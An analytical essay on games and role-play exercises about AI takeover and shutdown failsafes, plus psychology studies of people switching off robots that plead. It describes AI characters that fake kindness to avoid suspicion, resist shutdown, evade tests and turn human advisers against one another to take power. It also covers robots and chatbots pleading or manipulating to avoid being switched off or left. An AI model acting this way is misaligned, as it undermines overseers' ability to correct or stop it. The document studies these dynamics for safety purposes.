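Suspicion works better as a failsafe when people have more chances to notice the AI's growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each expansion and can no longer stop the AI after ten. They will catch it in time in about 40 per cent of games (1 − 0.95^10). To catch it nine times out of ten, they would need a 21 per cent chance at each expansion. If the AI needed thirty expansions instead of ten, a 7 per cent chance would be enough. A designer can therefore strengthen this failsafe by making people more watchful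 or by slowing the AI's growth. In *Universal Paperclips*, the supervisors' rationing slows the AI's growth, at least for a while.

In *Rogue AI Simulator*, suspicion of the AI depends on how it behaves. Surefire Games had a demo on Steam by August 2022, a year before the announcement that the date in the table of main games is based on. The AI works for a Department of Science and looks after human test subjects, who need food, sleep and learning. It collects resources to expand its facility and gets closer to domination as it learns more science. The player can meet the subjects' needs and win their loyalty, or skimp on them and thaw out replacements when they die. These choices determine which of the seven endings the player gets.

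Since the player can fake kindness, a failsafe of this kind mainly catches careless machines.

Both games also set the AI's motive in advance. In one, a sentient program tries to survive, and in the other, a machine seeks domination. Players learn that people are dangerous to an AI with such a motive, but not how an AI with an ordinary job might come to resist its owners. Some may conclude that a machine must fear death or love power to resist shutdown, but Russell's coffee-fetching machine would resist without either motive.

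### Playing a misaligned AI together

*The Treacherous Turn* is a tabletop role-playing game in which the players jointly act as one misaligned AI that starts with an odd goal in the modern world. A game master plays the humans who oppose it, and a web tool handles the arithmetic, the dice and the AI's upgrades. The game began as a project that Kokotajlo mentored at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to safety research. He announced it in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (2023).

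In the starter scenario, the AI is a game-playing system that finds itself in an unfamiliar game called reality. It scores points for expressions of human happiness and tries to score as many as it can. It resembles the AI that Soares and colleagues imagined, which drugs people to make them feel satisfied, but an expression of happiness is even easier to fake than the feeling. Players can see from the scoring, without being told that the AI is evil, that it will come into conflict with people who want actual happiness.

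Kokotajlo wants to help people "red team" AI safety, which means looking for weaknesses by taking the opponent's side. He suggests that someone with a view about how AGI will arrive, how laboratories will try to keep it safe and how governments will regulate it could write a scenario based on that view for others to play. A group could examine a particular failsafe this way. Like the facilitator of *Intelligence Rising*, the game master can go beyond what the designers anticipated. But the game master also decides how clever the humans are, so a failsafe that fails in one game might work in another.

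Because several people play one AI, they have to agree on what it does. Someone who proposes an action out of spite or curiosity will probably have to explain to the others how it raises the score, which a lone player at a computer doesn't have to do.

Both *The Treacherous Turn*'s starter scenario and *Universal Paperclips* give the AI a badly chosen goal. According to a historical note on the AI Alignment Forum, many people took this to be the lesson of the paperclip example, but Yudkowsky has since explained that he had another failure in mind, in which people give an AI a suitable goal and it ends up with a different one. That failure would be hard to turn into a role for a player, who needs to know the goal to pursue it.

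### An AI that can choose to help

In Arcen Games' strategy game *Heart of the Machine*, the player is a newly sentient AGI in a city run by corporations and chooses what goal to pursue. The game was on sale by February 2025 and had its full release on 6 March 2026. PC Gamer's reviewer sent androids to kill slum landlords and moved their tenants into free housing. Players can also rescue feral cats, found a cult or try to exterminate everyone. They raise the AI's intelligence by gathering processing power, first from server farms and later from the brains of thousands of people, who may not have volunteered.

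The corporation that released the AI doesn't shut it down, because it wants to see what the AI becomes and whether it can profit from it. The reviewer found this believable. This weakness differs from those in the suspicion games because the corporation knows the AI is dangerous and leaves it running anyway. It still defends its property, so an AI that steals corporate secrets will have to fight security teams.

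The game also has a doom tracker. Unlike the risk counter in the Cambridge mod, it measures time rather than the growth of AI, so a player can't slow it just by staying weak. A small or medium catastrophe arrives about every hundred turns, and a final one ruins the city after 1,000 turns by default. In more than 50 hours of play, the reviewer had delayed the final disaster but not prevented it. An AI that people switched off early couldn't help them, so a benevolent player has a reason to resist shutdown that the people in the city might share.

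But being stopped costs this player little. Garst (2025), in *Heart of the Machine lets you rule the world (or destroy it)*, reports that the game has no losing screen. An AI that dies in one timeline wakes in another and remembers its death. The other games vary a good deal in what the player stands to lose:

| Game | The AI's goal | How people can stop or limit it | What the player loses |
|---|---|---|---|
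| *Universal Paperclips* | Paperclips | Withholding trust, in the first stage only | Speed |
| *Endgame: Singularity* | Survival and growth | Termination on discovery | The AI |
| *Rogue AI Simulator* | Domination, openly or by deceit | A response to suspicion | The current attempt, but not the upgrades earned |
| *The Treacherous Turn* | Set by the scenario; happiness scores in the first one | Whatever the game master decides | Depends on the game master |
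| *Heart of the Machine* | The player's choice | Corporate security forces | One timeline |

### Whose motives does the player have?

People who recommend these games for teaching can point out that *Universal Paperclips* needs little explanation. Vice notes that whenever people try to play a game well, they improve themselves, seek efficiency and hoard, as theorists expect almost any capable AI to do. A player doesn't need to hate the supervisors to want more processors than they allow. *50 Years of Text Games* quotes Yudkowsky, who thought the game excelled at showing people what it is like to be something very far from human.

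Reviewers' enthusiasm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviews don't show what a player would have learned from the game alone. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* gives the right lesson, that an AI might destroy humanity without being hostile to it, but takes it from Bostrom's paper and quotes him at length. The Vice essayist also knew the theory.

One objection is that a human player supplies human motives. PC Gamer's reviewer described starting a world war, or killing everyone, "just to see what happens". Chris McElligott Park, the designer of *Heart of the Machine*, told Garst that what players do depends on who they are as people. He said many try to kill everybody because a perfect society is harder to build. Curiosity and impatience explain these choices, and a machine needn't have either. Isaksen and colleagues thought a superintelligence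 might inherit a human taste for domination if its makers started from a copy of a human brain, but they didn't assume this of machines in general.

Players also feel emotions that the role doesn't call for. The Vice essayist felt "fear and grief" while dismantling the paperclip AI, although the AI was only finishing its work. Schmalzer adds that even the screen and buttons keep the player outside the machine, which doesn't need them to read its own data.

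The objection is strongest where the player picks the goal. *Heart of the Machine* can teach a lot about power and temptation, but a player who resists the corporations is acting on their own wishes. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player's wishes hardly matter before the final choice, because every player has to release the HypnoDrones to continue. Human motives even get in the way at first, as they did for the Rhizome writer, who had to unlearn the habit of maximising money instead of clips. The player learns how a goal generates smaller goals, and that reasoning would also apply to a machine with no feelings.

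It teaches less about shutdown, because nobody in the game tries to switch the AI off. *The Treacherous Turn* comes closer to teaching about it, giving players a goal they didn't choose and human opponents who can respond.

A designer could test whether players resist shutdown to pursue the AI's goal or just to keep playing. Suppose an AI makes 10 paperclips a turn and has eight turns left when its owners ask it to stop. In one version, a player who obeys loses those 80 clips. In another, a better machine takes over and makes 12 clips a turn, and all 96 count towards the player's score. A player who cares only about paperclips should resist in the first version and obey in the second. One who resists in both probably just doesn't want the game to end, so the designer shouldn't treat that as evidence of how a paperclip machine would behave.

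## Games with several developers, where stopping depends on rivals

When only one laboratory in a game is building AI, its player can protect the whole world by installing a failsafe. If other players also have laboratories, that failsafe stops only the first player's AI, and a rogue AI from any other laboratory can still harm everyone.

### Six launches

Suppose six laboratories each launch a powerful AI, and each launch has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the launches are independent, the chance that all six go well is 0.95^6, or about 74 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 26 per cent, even though each laboratory can truthfully say that its own launch has a 95 per cent chance of going well.

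Suppose one laboratory installs a perfect failsafe. Its own risk falls to zero, but the other five still create a combined 23 per cent chance of catastrophe. The table compares this with other ways of sharing the risk.

| Risk from each launch | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Six at 5 per cent | 26 per cent |
| One at zero, five at 5 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Six at 2.5 per cent | 14 per cent |
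| Six at 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Five at 1 per cent, one at 20 per cent | 24 per cent |

The world gains far more if all six laboratories halve their risk than if one eliminates its risk. One careless laboratory can also undo most of what the other five achieve.

The calculation assumes that the AIs fail independently. If all six developers use the same method with the same hidden flaw, their AIs may fail together or not at all, and the total risk would be closer to 5 per cent. A designer who rolls a separate die for each AI is assuming that one laboratory's success is no evidence about the others' chances.

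### A careful laboratory in the AI Launch Game

In the AI Launch Game, an early design from an online forum, the computers take over and the game ends when any program's Power exceeds 10 billion. One player then rolls a six-sided die and adds 3. Everyone loses if the total is higher than the exponent of the ruling program's Safety score, which is 2 for a score in the hundreds and 5 for a score in the hundreds of thousands. A program therefore needs a Safety of at least 10,000 to have any chance of being safe, and at least a billion to be certain of it.

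Suppose two laboratories each have a Power of 986, which is too low for a program to launch itself, and a Safety of 101. One stays at that Power and spends every year on Safety, while its rival spends every year on Power.

| Years of research | Careful laboratory's Safety | Rival's Power | Chance that the rival's program launches itself on the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 996 | 9,730 | One in six |
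| 2 | 9,830 | 947,000 | One in two |
| 3 | 97,000 | 8.97 billion | Certain |
| 4 | 957,000 | Over 10 billion | The game is over |

The careful laboratory needs eight years to make its program certain to be safe, but the rival finishes in four. At that point, the careful laboratory's program would have a one-in-three chance of being safe. But the die roll applies to the rival's program, which still has a Safety of 101 and brings disaster whatever the roll.

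The basic rules give players a way to stop a rival company. Each company has a Market score, which decides its share of the profits. A company gets a black mark in any year when its share is no better than average and hasn't grown. After four black marks in a row, the company with the largest share takes it over and terminates its program, if launched. Academic laboratories have no Market score, so players can stop their programs only under optional rules. Under one of these, an academic laboratory loses its funding if its share of all announced Safety scores drops below 10 per cent or fails to grow for three years in a row. A more prestigious laboratory then takes it over, much as companies take over one another. Another optional rule allows audits.

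In a game of eight, an audit takes six votes, and the six players who vote for it lose a year of research, so each player has a reason to let the others vote. Under another optional rule, two launched programs can together destroy any laboratory with less than a tenth of their combined Power. Two programs with 9,730 Power each could destroy the careful laboratory, which has 986, so holding back would leave it open to attack.

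The winning conditions also divide the players. A company that deliberately launches a safe program wins alone. If a program launches itself and turns out to be safe, the company with the highest Market score and the academic laboratory with the highest Safety both win. The designer found that the game usually ends badly for the world when players disagree about whether someone else winning is better than everyone losing.

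### How *Intelligence Rising* works

*Intelligence Rising* leaves much more to negotiation. According to CSER, Avin conceived the game after taking part in a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 that "did not end well". For the first two years it had almost no fixed rules. Players chose their own roles, and the facilitator decided the results of their actions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. One game ended in a fictional 2035 with reports that somebody had developed AGI, and the sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

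Later versions have firmer rules. The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list four teams: the United States, China and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Some games use Microsoft or Baidu instead. A session lasts about four hours, and each round represents two years.

Every team has a budget and three kinds of power. Hard power is military force, soft power is influence, and cyber power is the ability to hack others and resist being hacked. In each round, a team takes two policy actions, at least one of them in public. Teams commit to these without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results together.

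A policy action can be almost anything, such as passing a law, bribing a rival's scientists or blockading Taiwan. A government can take only two actions, so if it uses both on an election, it has none left for AI.

Teams also assign their AI "talent", which represents researchers, data and computing power, to research projects. Avin and colleagues gave each project one die per unit of talent. On the slides, a 5 or 6 counts as a success, so a project with one die succeeds one time in three. If a single success is enough, a project with five dice succeeds 87 per cent of the time. A team can slow a rival's AI by hiring away its researchers or attacking them.

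Research advances through a technology tree with four levels and two lanes. One lane covers language and world modelling. The other covers reinforcement learning in increasingly complex environments, where an AI learns by trial and reward. New technologies unlock products, which raise a team's budget, and capabilities, which raise its powers. Automated propaganda, for example, adds a point of soft power. Some advances also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

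The fourth level leads to two possible systems, which the designers group under the name "radically transformative AI". AGI in this game is a single system that pursues goals. Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a collection of more specialised systems that can together do as much.

A team wins by safely developing either system, or by keeping its budget or one of its powers at least three points above every other team's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops transformative AI without enough safety work. The facilitator judges how much safety research supports the system and usually rolls a die to decide whether it is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differ somewhat in how they do this.

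Several teams often reach transformative AI on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system gives everyone a bad ending, as in the example of the six launches. Because the roll comes at the end of the game, a team that fails it has no turn left to shut its AI down. The players' failsafes are therefore the safety research, agreements and attacks on one another that come earlier in the game.

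### The collapse of the Singapore Agreement

Participants in one online session published accounts of how an agreement to halt capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) failed. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Alphabet and Tencent. The China player had played before and expected the others to be kind people who cared about making AI safe. That player planned to appear cooperative while secretly building up cyber power.

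The American team spent six years of game time negotiating a treaty, which the players named the Singapore Agreement after the voice channel they used. Under it, the United States would police capabilities research at Alphabet, China would do the same at Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research.

The agreement had two large gaps. It set up no arbiter to check for cheating, and companies that no player controlled hadn't signed it and kept improving their AI. In the first draft, China also promised not to hack anyone and to give up a point of cyber power. The China player left that line out of the second draft, and the American player, under pressure to sign before the round ended, didn't notice.

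China then came close to winning through cyber power alone. To prevent this, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet instead researched human-level decision-making, which unlocked AGI. The Alphabet player reasoned that somebody was going to build transformative AI, and that it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research. The player had wanted to keep the research secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so everyone saw it.

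The American team had already used both its actions and had about two minutes to decide what to do. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, leaving the company with one unit of talent. The Americans offered to submit to Chinese rule to try to restore cooperation, but their president was a populist, the game master gave the offer little chance of success, and the dice roll failed. They then backed Alphabet's attempt to build AGI, but the company had only one die left to roll, and the attempt failed.

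An American nuclear strike didn't reverse China's advantage. China spent years checking the safety of a CAIS system, deployed it successfully after rolling a ten-sided die, and used it to impose communist rule on the world.

One of the American players later regretted gambling with everyone's survival and compared it to Russian roulette. The player was unnerved by how easily they had given up cooperation for a slim chance of winning, and realised too late that another team winning would have been better than everyone losing.

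The victory conditions encouraged teams to risk launching an unsafe AI. A team about to lose to a rival whose AI will be safe can accept defeat or launch its own AI, which will be safe with probability *p* and will otherwise destroy the world. A player who cares only about winning should launch at any *p* above zero, while one who values a rival's safe victory 90 per cent as much as their own should launch only if *p* is above 90 per cent. The American player wanted a version of the game in which everyone could win together.

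In this session, China's attack stopped Alphabet after the agreement had failed to. But such an attack is a poor failsafe, because it would have stopped a safe AI as readily as a dangerous one. It provoked a nuclear strike, and the China player admitted that it was also a chance to weaken the United States. The result also depended heavily on chance and error. If the Alphabet player had understood the rule about secret actions, China might not have learned of the research in time, and the game master thought dice should have decided whether such research stayed secret.

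### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues of games played between September 2020 and July 2024 is a better guide to how such agreements usually end. It collects the reflections of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who had run 20, 19 and 15 games respectively, some of them jointly. It contains no measurements of the players.

Facilitators were supposed to complete a form about the main events and themes after each game, but there were forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had run none of the games, summarized each facilitator's forms to refresh their memory. Each facilitator then answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI, which patterns recurred in play, and how the games had changed their views. The three facilitators then sorted their answers into groups using virtual sticky notes.

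Companies almost always raced when their research was public. They told governments that safety was important, but either neglected it themselves until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team accepted, although many players knew about the risks and had spoken about them during the game.

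Some teams did pause earlier, and the facilitators found that games often went better when players stopped before reaching AGI or CAIS and used the time to check that AI was safe. Stopping early may be easier because no one has yet built anything worth stealing. A team with a finished system has already spent resources on it and fears that a rival will deploy first. Players also have a reason not to wait on the last turn, since a team that delays then may never find out what its AI would have done.

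Players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games. After such an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated.

A pact between four parties is likely to break even if each party is unlikely to cheat. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one will do so is 59 per cent (1 − 0.8^4). To bring that below 10 per cent, each party's chance of cheating would have to be under about 2.6 per cent. Verification therefore has to be very good, and every additional signatory makes the pact harder to maintain, even though leaving companies out was one of the faults of the Singapore Agreement.

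Theft was among the most common events in the games. Teams stole research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Theft creates another problem for a failsafe, because the original developer can switch off its own copy but not the thief's. The thief may also have less safety research, or too little time to adapt that research to an unfamiliar system.

In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying transformative AI. The facilitators became more worried about this over the years. They think a state that is behind would feel justified in attacking, because a rival's AI could end its independence. They came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement protecting each state's autonomy and values. They also became more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, provided that Western countries keep their autonomy.

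According to the study, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers, lost safety work and gave everybody a reason to hurry. The published session is a partial exception, because the attack on Alphabet reduced the chance of a reckless AGI launch and China later deployed its own system safely. But the players also fought a war in which one side used nuclear weapons.

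Players had the best chance of a good ending when they built trust over years and signed treaties with strong verification. Even then, the facilitator typically rolled a die to decide how the game ended. The die roll reflects the designers' view that an agreement gives people time to solve the technical problem but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Designers who study their own game

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about the study's weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they regularly compared notes, so their recollections aren't independent. They also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that failed to act early, and later reported that governments fell behind in most games. That result shows that players seldom found a way around the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule holds for real governments.

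The players weren't typical of the public either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge. In at least 10 games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk.

Expert players make the actions more realistic, but they may also share an outlook. This bias strengthens the finding about delay, because if people who already worried about AI wouldn't postpone a launch, players who worried less probably wouldn't have either. However, the players may have launched because it was a game and they wanted to see what happened.

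The findings about particular countries are much weaker. The facilitators saw China act more consistently and responsibly than the United States, but most of the players came from Europe and the United States and had to imagine how the Chinese government would behave. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and agreements, but this result depends on how those players portrayed Republicans.

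Surveys could show how the game affects players' beliefs. CSER describes surveys before and after play and promises academic publications based on them. The 2025 study contains none of these results, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the evaluation as forthcoming. They say large changes in players' beliefs are possible, based on talking to people during and just after games.

### *Race to AGI* and *The Endgame*

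In *Race to AGI*, Abecassis (2024) describes a board game he designed as the final project for a course on AI governance. Players run American AI laboratories and compete for prestige and income. They can fall behind foreign adversaries, lose control to the US government or lose control of a rogue AI.

Laboratories with better products earn more and attract more investment and talent. Abecassis wanted players to feel how hard this makes it to find time, money or computing power to keep an AI under control and protect it from theft. He took inspiration from *Daybreak*, a board game in which governments work together against climate change, but his players compete.

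In *Race to AGI*, a government takeover is one of the dangers. A takeover is a defeat for a laboratory, but it might be the public's only way to make several rival laboratories stop at once. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found that nationalisation did the most to solve the coordination problem. A player of *Race to AGI* who tries to avoid a takeover may therefore be working against a failsafe.

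*The Endgame*, a role-play for about 40 people by D. Scott Phoenix, has far looser rules. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer who took part in a test in Berkeley, explains that teams had no fixed limit on their resources. The OpenAI team, for example, could release a new model just by declaring that it had. The game master decided the results over three rounds. The United States and China went to war early on.

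When players have no resources to manage, they can't learn what they would give up in a race by doing safety work. The essay proposes limits on talent, computing power and money, and perhaps a rule that everyone else loses if the AI achieves its aim. That rule would give rivals a common reason to stop the AI, but each team could still seek an advantage over the others while doing so, which is how the Singapore Agreement failed.

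### When the AI has a player of its own

Nobody plays the AI in *Intelligence Rising*. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which somebody plays the AI and can interfere with whatever the humans agree on. The forecast drew on earlier wargames. It describes superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027 and has two endings: in one the race continues, and in the other people slow it down.

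In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recounts a session with about a dozen people, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler played the AI and first rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity.

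Another participant has described two sessions. In one, the United States had a government that was unusually competent and worried about AI. That government led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other session, the government with those traits was China's, and the AIs won easily.

The difference came from bargaining power. China had good reason to accept the pause the United States proposed, because the United States was offering to give up a race it would probably have won. China had little to offer when it proposed one, because the Americans had more computing power and were willing to run the risk. It couldn't even get Brazil's support, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to build a coalition. One of the organisers thought a bolder China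 might have done better.

Two sessions are too few to establish a rule, and the scenario fixed in advance which government would be competent. Still, the result makes sense, because a pause is easiest to arrange if the leader wants it, but the leader also gives up the most by pausing.

The second session also went wrong in ways that the rules of *Intelligence Rising* don't directly represent. The AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits. American laboratories failed to detect this because their tests mostly looked for blatant misconduct, which the AI would have avoided anyway. By then, everyone with influence relied on AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to advance their own aims. An AI could therefore weaken a pact by persuading the people who signed it, without attacking anyone or disabling a switch.

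At one stage, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production now equalled a larger share of the computing power that remained. Destroying computers slows AI down, but it also gives an advantage to whoever can replace them first.

Adler points out that the AI in this exercise is only as clever as the person playing it. A real superintelligence would presumably find better plans, so a failsafe that works in the exercise might still fail in reality. The exercise gives clearer evidence that a failsafe is inadequate when a human player defeats it in an afternoon.

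Other organisations can adapt the exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes running it once unchanged and then rewriting it to cover animal welfare. This may help with a problem Gruetzemacher and colleagues raise about their own work. They want other teams to run such games so that people can compare the results.

RAND, an American research organisation, uses a narrower format in its *Day After AGI* exercises. Participants play members of a US National Security Council committee who recommend a response to a crisis over advanced AI. This format is useful for studying one government's decisions, but because every participant plays an American official, no rival player can reject a proposed pause.

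### What the games anticipated and what they lacked

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to surprise players and partly to keep the politics familiar. By 2024, the game's faster timeline had proved more accurate than their own estimates. The game had also included a surge of popular AI products, though not ChatGPT in particular, and chips became as contentious in the games as in real politics.

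Gruetzemacher saw another parallel in the effect of American elections, though he was not a neutral judge because he had helped write the rule about them. In *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, he told Axios in March 2025 that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that this was "exactly what we're seeing right now".

The same game gives small companies too little weight. Its technology teams are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although start-ups developed many of the most innovative systems. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. They also struggled to represent companies that release their models for anyone to download. Both gaps matter for a failsafe, because more developers mean more launches, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

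Real companies have adopted safety rules, but one company's rules don't bind the others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a different framework for developing AI safely, with little visible progress towards a common standard. In the games, as in the example of the six launches, the combined risk from all the developers is what matters.

*Intelligence Rising* also makes small pauses hard to represent. A real laboratory could halt one training run for a few weeks to investigate a fault, then resume. In the game, each round lasts two years, so a team that stops its research gives up far more. The AI Futures Project's rounds last a few months, which is closer to the length of such a pause but still long when superintelligence is only nine months away.

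A designer could add a smaller pause by letting a team publicly set aside half of its research dice for one round. A team with six dice would then roll three, and if one success is enough, its chance of advancing would fall from 91 to 70 per cent. The team would slow down but keep its place in the race, and its rivals could see this restraint before deciding whether to hold back too.

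## What people do when the choice is theirs

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of how players decide whether to stop an AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists told or invited people to switch off a robot. Because the robots were harmless, the experiments can show what makes people reluctant to use a switch, but not how much risk would overcome that reluctance.

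### Switching off a robot that begs

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues recruited 49 people, most of them connected with Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each spent eight minutes alone with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The two played Mastermind together, a game of finding a hidden combination of colours. The robot gave some participants clever suggestions and others poor ones. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

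The participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. The switch was a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as they turned it, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The experimenter did not pressure the participants further, and they could have left the robot on.

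All the participants switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others. The average time from the order to the end of the turn was 11.8 seconds with a robot that was neither clever nor agreeable, 15.3 seconds with one that was clever but disagreeable, 17.7 seconds with one that was agreeable but not clever, and 34.5 seconds with one that was both clever and agreeable.

After a software fault and some procedural errors, the team could analyse only 38 people, including just eight in each group with a clever robot. They warned readers to treat the results with great care. Even if none of 38 people refuses, the true refusal rate could be as high as 8 per cent. The robot begged everyone, so the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

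In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, with an average age of about 23. Each participant planned a week's activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then answered its questions about their preferences. The robot joked and talked about itself with half the participants and kept strictly to the task with the rest. A hidden experimenter chose its replies.

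After ten minutes, a voice from a loudspeaker told the participant, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of each group, the robot then cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would stay dark. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. The difference is about 28 percentage points, though with samples this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 42.

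The robot's friendliness had no significant effect on the decision. It did affect how long people hesitated, but in the opposite direction from what the team had predicted. Among those who switched off an objecting robot, people who had met the chatty version waited 6.2 seconds, and those who had met the businesslike version waited 14.4. The team suggested that an emotional outburst is harder to make sense of when it comes from a machine that has shown no feelings before. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. Times also varied so much in the businesslike group that a few very slow people may account for a good part of the difference.

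Some of the 14 people who left the robot on gave more than one reason for doing so. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice. Two hoped it would go on talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its objection. A designer who assumed all 14 believed the robot could suffer would be wrong about several of them.

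### An invitation and an order

The participants disagreed about whether the voice from the loudspeaker had made a request or offered them a free choice. Horstmann and colleagues asked them to rate it from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), and the average was 2.9. Someone who thought it was a free choice had less reason to ignore the robot's objection.

Orders can be very effective. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, based on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, people believed they were giving a robot electric shocks. An experimenter urged them to continue whenever they wanted to stop, and every participant went up to the maximum voltage. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, the experimenter gave participants the order in the title. Three refused, and most of the others stood up to hit the robot within 25 seconds.

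Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, tested whether people would follow an instruction to turn off a robot that asked them not to. The 106 participants were students in Hungary who had never dealt with a humanoid robot. The experimenter told them beforehand to turn off the robot, a Nao, after guiding it across a board of tiles or finishing a similar task. When they were about to turn it off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." According to the paper, 35 of them (33 per cent) didn't turn it off.

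This figure is close to the 30 per cent in the German study, but it measures something different. Some of the 35 told the experimenter, who was sitting behind a partition, that they didn't know what to do, rather than refusing. The experimenter assured them that they could safely turn the robot off, and the paper's description of the procedure implies that everyone eventually did. So one third is the share who didn't carry out the order at once. The experiment also had no group with a silent robot, so we can't tell how many would have paused anyway.

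Some participants had supervised the robot during the task, some had worked with it as equals, and some had only talked to it. The share who left it on was similar in all three groups. But supervisors who turned it off did so faster than the others, and supervisors who left it on took longer to decide. The team interprets this to mean that people who have been giving a robot orders find it harder to accept a request from it.

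The doctoral thesis *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024) concludes that about a third of people will obey such a request regardless of context. Őrsi tested only three versions of a short task, with one type of robot and one kind of participant, which is too little to support that conclusion. He also infers that his participants were more distracted than those in the German study, because his slowest group took 45.2 seconds and the longest average in the German study was 14.4 seconds. However, only his times include people who left the robot on.

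| Study | Participants | What people heard from the experimenter | Who left the robot on | Average hesitation, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | 38 analysed, mostly linked to a technical university | An order | Nobody; every robot begged | 11.8 to 34.5 seconds |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 85, mostly students | An invitation | 13 of 43 with an objecting robot, 1 of 42 with a silent one | 4.3 to 14.4 seconds |
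| Őrsi and colleagues | 106 students | An order, given in advance | 35, including some who asked what to do; every robot objected | 8.8 to 45.2 seconds |

None of these people had been told the robot was dangerous, and a plea would presumably move a player less if they believed the AI was about to kill everyone. But the experiments give a designer some reason to let the AI plead. Most failsafes in games work or fail for mechanical reasons, whereas in two of these studies some people chose to leave the robot on.

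In a game for several players, the effect of a plea would depend on how many of them must agree to use the switch. If three players each had a 30 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the others, and any one of them could press the switch, the AI would escape shutdown only about 3 per cent of the time, when all three gave in. If all three had to agree instead, they would stop the AI only 34 per cent of the time. Real players would talk to one another, and one sympathetic or frightened person might sway the rest.

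### Shutdowns without a plea

People can find it unpleasant to shut down a machine even when it doesn't speak. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were following their work, and then pressed a button to turn it off. For half of them, all its motors cut out at once, as in an ordinary robot, while for the others the arm first folded slowly inwards.

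Most of the students who saw the sudden stop described it in negative terms, as if the robot had died. Most of those who saw the arm fold up said the robot had gone to sleep, and this group also rated it as more likeable and more intelligent. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would refuse, but it suggests that the animation a game plays after a shutdown could affect how players judge their decision, even if the consequences are identical.

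Researchers have studied what happens when a user tries to say goodbye to a chatbot, which is milder than shutting it down. For one experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers aimed to recruit 200 people for each of six conditions and paid them $3 each. After a 15-minute conversation, participants sent the chatbot a farewell. Depending on the condition, it might plead with them, ask where they were going, ignore the farewell or write as though they needed its permission to leave. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), people stayed longer and sent more messages with every such tactic than in the control conditions. Some felt angry, guilty or "creeped out".

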